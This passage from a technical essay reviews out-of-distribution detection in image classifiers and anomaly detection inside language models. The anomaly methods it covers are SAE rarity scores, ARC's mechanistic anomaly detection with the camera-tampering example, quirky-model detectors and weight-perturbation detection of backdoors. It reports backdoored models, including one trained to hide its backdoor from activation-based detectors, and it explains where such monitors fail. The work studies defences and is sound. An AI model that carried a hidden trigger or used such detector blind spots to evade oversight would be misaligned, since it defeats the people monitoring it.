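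Lee and Kang explain the loss geometrically. Each set of unusual images shifts the average activation in some direction from its average on ordinary images. When a linear detector is fitted to one set and applied to another whose shift is at an angle θ to the first, it loses a fraction 1 − cos θ of the possible separation. For detectors that used information about which class an image was near, the cosine averaged 0.42, so they lost 58 percent of the separation on average. For detectors that used only summaries such as the smallest distance, it averaged 0.91, a loss of 9 percent. Tuning a single constant on a designated set of unusual images, which is common practice, caused no measurable loss.

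Scores based on the logits can mistake ordinary images for unusual ones and unusual images for ordinary ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its categories, so uncertainty about their labels is reasonable. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6. The classifiers were also as confident about photographs of striped textures as about ordinary images. Across 14 networks, the average FPR95 of such scores was above 60 percent.

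A text classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had an FPR95 above 92 percent on two other collections of sentence pairs. This is less clearly a failure because one of the collections has the same task and labels, so the classifier should probably accept it.

### Why mimics are the worst case

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it was 95 percent accurate. When they then used Mahalanobis distance to detect photographs of dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The activations for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats.

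The network was trained only to tell cats, airplanes and trucks apart, so its training did not reward distinguishing cats from dogs. Fur, legs or a rounded outline would be enough to separate a cat from an airplane or a truck. Dogs have all three, so a dog's activations fall in the cat cluster, which makes it hard to detect as unusual. A submarine might share few of these cues with any class, and its activations could then end up far from all three clusters, making it easier to detect.

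At that point, changing the score can't help because, as with metamers, any detector that reads only that layer gives inputs with the same activation the same score. If dogs and cats are spread over the same region in the same proportions, every such detector has an AUROC of 0.5. A threshold that flags half the dogs also flags half the cats. Softmax and energy scores can't help either, because the network computes its logits from the same activations.

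Mimics that work through interference in a wide layer can be easier to detect. Their activation vectors can be quite unlike a real trigger's, and Mahalanobis distance could flag them if ordinary inputs rarely vary in the directions that separate the two. Mimics that share a cue with the trigger are harder to detect, because by the last hidden layer the network may have discarded whatever distinguishes them from the trigger.

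Good training can make some unusual inputs harder to detect. Engineers design and train classifiers to ignore lighting so that they recognise a horse in any light. Li and colleagues point out that this conflicts with using the same network's outputs to detect a change in lighting. The better the farm classifier becomes at recognising horses after dark, the harder it may be to tell from its last layer that a photograph of a cow was taken at night.

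### Attempts to fix the scores

Li and colleagues tested most of the common remedies. One combines outputs with activations, in the hope that each will reveal unusual inputs that the other misses. Adding a softmax score to Mahalanobis distance helped some networks to detect textures, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, a well-known method that also combines outputs and activations, was inconsistent too. For example, in a later benchmark, *ICONIC-444* (2026), ViM had an AUROC of 0.62 with one network on the unusual images most like the network's training data, compared with 0.84 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.91 for a method called GRAM.

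Another remedy, outlier exposure, shows the network unusual images during training and rewards it for giving every class the same probability. The training loss becomes

L = (average error on ordinary images) + α × (average error on outliers, with equal probabilities as the target)

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, training with outliers improved detection on most sets of unfamiliar objects but not on handwritten digits. It also lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered images of familiar objects, which the network should still have recognised. The benefit depends heavily on which outliers are used. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, *AOE* (2026) reports that outlier exposure gave an AUROC of 0.999 on Tiny ImageNet but only 0.767 on CIFAR-10. The outliers used in training probably resembled Tiny ImageNet.

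Adding an explicit "other" class has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble the "other" examples, in that class, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines.

Ensembles and related methods measure how much plausible networks disagree, on the theory that they will disagree more about unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement reflects uncertainty about the network's weights, which shrinks as ordinary training data accumulate. With unlimited photographs of airplanes, dogs and trucks, there would be almost no uncertainty about the weights, but the network could still encounter unfamiliar objects. In an experiment with these classes, more training data made detection worse.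 But the experiment varied only the last layer, whereas separately trained networks also differ in their earlier layers. An ensemble of such networks might detect attacks like Nakkiran's, designed to fool only one network. It would be less useful against ordinary attacks, which often fool separately trained networks too, or against inputs with a cue that all the networks had learned.

Larger networks and more varied training data help more reliably because they lead a network to represent more distinctions, but they don't remove the problem. The largest network Li and colleagues tested was a version of DINOv2 trained on a very large collection of internet images. In that network, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still over 5 percent, and real detectors did worse.

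Generative models estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution, but a detector needs to know how much more probable it is under some other distribution. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and unusual ones follow a normal distribution around 2, both with a variance of 1. A detector using a perfect model of the ordinary inputs flags the inputs furthest from 0 on either side. The best detector flags those with the largest x, because the unusual distribution is exp(2x − 2) times as dense as the ordinary one at x. The AUROCs work out to 0.86 for the first detector and 0.92 for the second.

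The same conflict appeared with real activations. Mahalanobis distance amounts to a simple generative model with one cluster per class. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced its measured covariance with a cruder one, the model fitted ordinary ImageNet activations less well but detected unusual images better. They also report that the training loss of a modern image generator, the Diffusion Transformer, did not work for detecting unusual images.

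### Benchmarks in 2026

Defenders of these detectors can point out that many of them work well when the unusual inputs are not mimics. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, applied 21 detectors to EVA02-L, an accurate ImageNet classifier, and reported the best result for each set of unusual images:

| Unusual images | Best FPR95 | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% | 0.998 |
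| NINCO, checked to exclude ImageNet objects | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD, also checked | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 0.833 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

These figures somewhat overstate practical performance, since nobody can choose the best detector for an unknown set in advance, but they still show progress. In Sun and colleagues' 2021 tests, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of only 0.55 with ResNet-50. In 2026, newer versions that first rescale each activation vector to the same length were the best detectors for several networks.

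Rozumnyi and colleagues built the last set in the table from natural mimics. It contains 655 images from ImageNet's validation set. Human checkers had accepted them as members of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, but later annotators found that they belonged to none of them. One image, which ImageNet labels an electric ray, shows a freshwater fish called a Denison barb. More than half show a close relative of the labeled category, such as another breed or a related species.

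Across eight classifiers, the lowest FPR95 on these images was 64.4 percent, so every detector accepted most of them at the usual threshold. With 655 images, the sampling error is less than 4 percentage points, which is far too small to explain the difference from the other benchmarks.

Whether accepting them is a detection error depends on the task. Rozumnyi and colleagues count an image as unusual if its object belongs to no ImageNet category, which makes the barb unusual. But the barb is ordinary if the task is to detect inputs from a different source, because it came from the same websites and passed the same checks as the rest of ImageNet. The training images went through similar checks and probably contain similar mistakes, so the classifier may even have learned to call such fish electric rays.

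Another experiment by Rozumnyi and colleagues offers a partial defence against the argument of Li and colleagues. It uses models like CLIP, which compare an image with any written label. The detector has two lists, one of ImageNet's categories and one of other things, called negative labels. It scores an image by the share of its total similarity that falls on the first list:

s(x) = (similarity to ImageNet labels) / (similarity to ImageNet labels + similarity to negative labels)

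The similarity to each label is exp(cosine / 0.01), so small differences in cosine can change the score a lot. Suppose the fish image has a cosine of 0.30 with "electric ray", 0.32 with "Denison barb", and negligible similarity to any other label. The image's score is 1 if "Denison barb" is not on the negative list. Adding it lowers the score to exp(30) / (exp(30) + exp(32)), or 0.12, and the detector flags the image.

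The choice of negative labels made a large difference. The table gives the FPR95 on the 655 images, averaged over eight models and for the best of them, SigLIP2-g:

| Negative labels | Average FPR95 | SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|
| None, best score from the logits | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| 5,000 words from a general dictionary | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of ImageNet's categories, suggested by a language model | 58.6% | 51.3% |
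| The correct names of the objects in the test images | 13.8% | 6.0% |

Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that these models already represent the differences needed to detect most of the mimics, and that the right vocabulary is missing. This makes the models different from the small network that couldn't distinguish dogs from cats. Supplying the correct names doesn't remove the difficulty that Li and colleagues describe, because the names are also an oracle and work because someone had already identified the fish.

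## Detecting unusual processing inside language models

The farm classifier learned from a fixed set of photographs, so its builders could compare any new photograph with that set. This is much harder for a language model trained on a large part of the internet. Outsiders usually can't search the training data, and almost any new text resembles something in it. A recipe in the form of a legal contract may be new as a whole, even though the model has seen many recipes and contracts. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, note that truly out-of-distribution text is hard to define for such models.

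Some researchers look for unusual processing inside the model. One method scores how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can describe the model's activations. Another, mechanistic anomaly detection, flags outputs that a network produces through an unusual internal process. A model can process unfamiliar text in the ordinary way, so these methods may not flag inputs that a comparison with the training data would.

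### A score based on rare features

Suresh and colleagues read an activation x from the residual stream, pass it through an SAE and compute

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the activation of SAE feature i, z lists all the activations, and Dz is the decoder's reconstruction of x. The first term is the squared reconstruction error divided by s, the median error on the SAE's training data. In the second term, pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. Rare features add the most to the score, a feature active on half the examples adds nothing, and more common features lower it. The paper calls F an energy score, but it is unrelated to the energy score that classifiers compute from logits.

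Suppose an SAE trained on farm stories has a "horse" feature that is active on 10 percent of tokens, a "farm" feature active on 20 percent and a third feature active on 0.1 percent. The natural logarithms of the odds against each feature being active are 2.2, 1.4 and 6.9. Let s be 2.

| Text | Squared error | Horse, farm and rare feature | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A horse, spelled correctly | 2 | 3, 2, 0 | 1 + 9.4 = 10.4 |
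| A horse, with a typo | 3 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.5 + 14.1 = 15.6 |
| An unnamed cow that activates "horse" | 2 | 1.5, 2, 0 | 1 + 6.1 = 7.1 |

The typo raises the score because it activates a rare feature and makes the reconstruction worse. The mimic gets the lowest score of the three because it activates only familiar features, and it activates "horse" more weakly than a real horse does, which makes the penalty smaller.

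The first term, which measures reconstruction error, is about 1 for a typical training token because s is the median error. The average scores in the paper are above 500, so if Suresh and colleagues applied the formula exactly as written, nearly all of each average comes from the feature term.

### Typos in a model that has never seen one

Suresh and colleagues trained a small, 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain no typos, so text with typos is a clear case of out-of-distribution input. The model reads one character at a time, so a typo doesn't change how the text splits into tokens. The researchers then added one typo to each of a chosen share of words by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key, or changing capitals.

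In the sixth layer, the number of different SAE features active anywhere in a story rose almost linearly with the share of words with typos. When every word had a typo, the count was nearly 30 percent higher than for the original stories.

The score also separated altered stories from clean ones. The table gives AUROCs for the SAE score, for Mahalanobis distance, and for entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty:

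| Detector | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| SAE score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

Style had an effect too. The average score was 528 for the training stories, 558 for modern poetry and 600 for Shakespeare.

Suresh and colleagues then tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Typos in 5 percent of the question words lowered the model's accuracy from 66.7 to 51.0 percent. The number of active SAE features rose with the number of typos. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, whose activations outsiders can't read, fell from 82.1 to 74.9 percent with the same share of typos, and to 68.8 percent with typos in 75 percent of words.

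More than half of GPT-4o mini's loss thus came with the first few typos, which would be odd if every typo did similar harm. Memorization could explain this, since one typo might keep a model from recognizing a question it saw in training. On a version of MMLU designed to exclude such questions, Llama fell from 53.7 to 46.3 percent with typos in 75 percent of words. This 7.4-point drop is less than half the drop on the original benchmark, despite fifteen times as many typos. Typos seem to hurt the model, but the fall to 51 percent probably overstates the harm to its reasoning.

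The score can also help choose training examples. Suresh and colleagues sorted stories with typos into ten equal groups by score, fine-tuned a copy of the small model on each group, and tested every copy on the same new stories. They left the typos out of the training loss so that the model would learn to read typos without producing them. Copies trained on stories above the 70th percentile had a loss more than 3 percent lower than the copy trained on the lowest tenth. With typos in 80 percent of words, training on the top tenth reduced the loss by 2.9 percent when the stories were sorted by SAE score, 1.6 percent when sorted by Mahalanobis distance, and 0.1 percent when sorted by entropy.

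High-scoring stories may have a richer vocabulary, which would make them better training material with or without typos. Fine-tuning on the same stories without typos would test this. The gains in Llama were minimal. Suresh and colleagues suggest that its training data probably already contained many typos, which again shows how hard it is to find text that is new to a large model.

### Are the extra features the model's own?

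Suresh and colleagues call the extra features spurious, meaning that the model infers concepts that aren't in the text. But some of these features may be correct. For example, swapping two letters in "form" gives "from", so a feature for "from" should be active.

Some of the extra active features may come from the SAE itself. Suppose a typo moves the activation in a single new direction that overlaps slightly with each of ten SAE features. The SAE has no feature for the new direction, so it may use all ten to approximate it. The number of active features would then rise by ten, although the activation had moved in only one new direction. SAEs give misleading decompositions of steering vectors for a similar reason.

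Suresh and colleagues trained three more SAEs from different random weights and got nearly identical results, so the result wasn't an accident of training one SAE. But all the SAEs were trained on the same clean stories, so typos were new to all of them. A more informative test would be to retrain the SAE on stories with typos while leaving the model unchanged. If a few new features then replaced most of the extra ones, the original count would mainly reflect the SAE's limits. An untrained copy of the model would be another useful control, as it is for other claims based on SAEs.

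Changing the model gives some evidence about whether the features harm performance. Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama so that its SAE features on error-filled speech transcripts moved toward their average on clean versions of the same passages. Accuracy on questions about the transcripts rose from 49.5 to 58.3 percent, but accuracy on the clean passages rose almost as much, from 60.0 to 67.9 percent. The gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.6 points, so most of the benefit must have come from something other than repairing the damage from transcription errors. Ablating only the extra features would be a more direct test.

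A detector can work even if the extra features come from the SAE rather than the model, as long as they appear reliably on unusual text. Their origin matters if someone wants to interpret them as the concepts that confused the model.

### The usual reason for an output

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) begins with the example of a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In all the training examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. Later, the model predicts that the diamond will appear, but only because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The predicted image is the same in both cases, so the output can't distinguish them. The proposal is to find an explanation of how the model normally arrives at "the diamond appears", then check whether that explanation holds for the new input. "ELK" stands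 for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal information it has, such as that someone will tamper with the cameras.

Detecting unusual processing differs from ordinary anomaly detection because the outlier is the model's handling of the input. The Alignment Research Center notes that a model may handle a strange input normally or a harmless one abnormally. In one of its examples, a detector for squares in computer-drawn images normally activates because the drawing program placed a square in the centre. Four separate lines that happen to meet in the right places can also activate it. An explanation of the activation that goes back to the drawing instructions would distinguish this mimic from a square the program placed.

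A real explanation would contain many reasons, some of which might be bad. The Alignment Research Center suggests choosing a small number ε larger than the total share of bad reasons in the training data. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the cases could then be the complete set of good ones. The method flags a new case if at least one of these sets fails to explain it.

For example, suppose the diamond appears in 90 percent of cases because nobody tries to steal it, in 9.5 percent because a guard stops the thief, and in 0.5 percent because of tampering. With ε at 1 percent, an acceptable set of reasons must include the first two but can leave out tampering, so the method flags only tampering. If the guard had stopped a thief in only 0.4 percent of cases, an acceptable set could leave out the guard too, and the method would flag a successful defence.

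The Alignment Research Center considers such false alarms a serious problem, since people may want a model to find new solutions. One possible remedy is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a new defence keeps the diamond in place, the diamond causes both readings. A thief has to deceive the camera and the plate separately, so the two readings no longer have a common cause.

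Nobody yet knows how to find such explanations for a large model. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner". In *Returning to ARC*, the organization's executive director expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. Experimenters have meanwhile built detectors that need no explanation. These detectors record some trace of the model's processing on trusted examples and flag inputs whose trace looks different.

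### Language models with a planted quirk

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many anomaly detectors on fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each question came with a character's name. They trained the models to answer correctly for names in one group, such as Alice, and to give the answer from a faulty rule for names in the other, such as Bob. Each detector learned only from trusted examples, which were easy questions with Alice-like names. It then had to flag the Bob-like cases among hard questions with names it had not seen.

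An earlier version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by detecting that "Alice" was missing. Johnston and colleagues gave each group 16 names. In Mistral, this change made detection harder or no easier on every task except modular addition.

The detectors used two main kinds of trace, activations and attributions. An attribution estimates how much ablating an attention head would change the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". Together, the attributions for all the heads roughly describe how the model reached its answer. The table gives AUROCs for both kinds of trace, combined over layers. Both use the local outlier factor as the score, which measures how isolated an example is compared with its nearest neighbours.

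| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attribution | Llama, activations | Llama, attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
| Natural language inference | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558 | 0.553 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic but unreliably on other tasks. The near-chance results for Llama on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) aren't a failure of the detectors, because Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently on that task. The results on sentiment are a clearer failure, because both detectors in the table did poorly even though Llama had learned that quirk.

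Mistral's results on natural language inference are the best evidence that a model can process an input unusually even when its activations look ordinary. The activation detector was at chance, while the attribution detector reached 0.957. But this was one of many combinations of detectors and tasks tested, and the same attribution detector fell below chance on sentiment. Averaged over all tasks and layers, the two performed about equally in Mistral, at 0.850 for attribution and 0.846 for activations, and simply combining them didn't help.

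Detection was about as good on questions where both rules give the same answer, so the detectors didn't depend on the model being wrong. They may have detected the model's use of the faulty rule, or only its recognition that the name belonged to Bob's group. Training the model to answer correctly for some Bob-like names would help distinguish these possibilities.

Johnston and colleagues also tried a simpler variant of the SAE score, which counts the features that are active on a test input but were never active on the trusted examples. Across tasks and layers, its AUROC correlated at 0.99 with that of Mahalanobis distance. Rewriting activations as SAE features therefore gave almost no new information about these quirks.

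Detectors did better when they could also use the unlabelled test examples. One such method reached 0.975 on the sentiment task with Mistral and 0.789 with Llama. It probably benefits from having many Bob-like cases together, so it would be less useful for detecting the first unusual case.

### Small changes to the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, detect anomalies from how a model's loss responds to changes in its weights, rather than from its activations. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how each one affects the loss on trusted examples and on the test input. Because the correct answer to the test input is unknown, they measure its loss against the model's original answer. If two inputs depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together, so they flag an input as anomalous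 when its loss has a low average correlation with those of the trusted examples.

The horse feature shows how this works. Changing its weights by δ and its bias by β changes the readout for an input x by δ · x + β. If all the changes are independent and equally large on average, the correlation between two inputs x and y is

(x · y + 1) / √((x · x + 1)(y · y + 1))

| Input | Activation | Readout | Correlation with the horse by day, (5, 1, 0) |
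|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hidden horse | (4, 1, 0) | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Cow at night | (4, 1, 6) | 0.6 | 0.58 |

The two inputs have the same readout, but changing the weight on darkness affects only the cow. The real method also lets a weight vary more if the trusted examples hardly depend on it. If the darkness weight varied twice as much as the others, the cow's correlation would fall to 0.33.

Keenan and colleagues mostly tested the method on backdoors, which are responses that someone has trained a model to give when a hidden trigger appears. One backdoor made Gemma 2 2B give a fixed hostile reply whenever the user's biography described a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.554, and the best of four activation-based detectors reached 0.761. The new method reached 0.982. It also worked on a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based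 detectors.

A version that compares all the test inputs at once reached 1.0 on a quirky arithmetic task, in which Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum. Johnston and colleagues' detectors also reached 1.0 on arithmetic, and the newer test was easier because it had one name per group and no shift from easy to hard questions, so the result isn't evidence of an advance over their work. A sentiment task would be more informative.

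The method did less well on ordinary out-of-distribution images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on the unusual images most like the training data was 0.865, compared with 0.906 for nearest-neighbour distance. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per text for Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and using the slower method only on the cases it flags.

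A backdoor is probably easier to detect than an accidental false activation. Training adds the backdoor to a model that must otherwise behave normally, so Keenan and colleagues expect it to rely on weights that matter little for ordinary inputs. They confirmed this in a small image network. A mimic, by contrast, usually activates a feature through the weights the feature always uses.

### When the feature is ordinary but the route is not

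Interference is the clearest case of an ordinary feature being activated in an unusual way. In the earlier example, twenty features that each overlap with the target by 0.05 produce the same readout as the target alone. Attribution could distinguish the two cases. When the target is present, ablating that one feature removes the whole projection, but when the twenty features mimic it, ablating any one of them removes only 5 percent. The SAE score should also rise, because twenty features are active instead of one. If each is active on 1 percent of training tokens at a strength of 1, they add 92 to the score, compared with 4.6 for the target alone. The score would indicate that the input was unusual, but not that "horse" was the feature in error.

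The cow at night activates the horse feature in the usual way. Each dimension contributes exactly as much to the readout as it does for the half-hidden horse, so attribution to this readout can't distinguish the two. The SAE score can distinguish them only if darkness activates rare features. Changing the weights separates them, as the table showed, but only by detecting darkness, which didn't contribute to the false activation. By the Alignment Research Center's definition, a detector would be right to accept the cow, because the model processed it in the normal way.

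In the repeated-word case, the model produces a normal final vector through unusual processing. An SAE would give the last copy of the word about the same score as a first token, and could at most reveal that the text seems to contain many first tokens. An attribution detector could find the difference in the first attention layer if it measured the effect of each earlier token, because a real first token has no earlier tokens. Johnston and colleagues' detectors measured only whole attention heads, so they might miss this difference.

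For Claude's answer about Karpathy's paper, an SAE score would probably be low, since "known answer" features are active whenever the model answers a familiar question. The route to the answer might still be unusual, because a guessed title may depend mostly on features for the field, while a recalled one should depend on features specific to the person. Researchers could test this by asking about papers by many different authors, using correctly recalled titles as the trusted examples. The detector would probably also flag correctly guessed titles, the same kind of false alarm as flagging a new way to protect the diamond.
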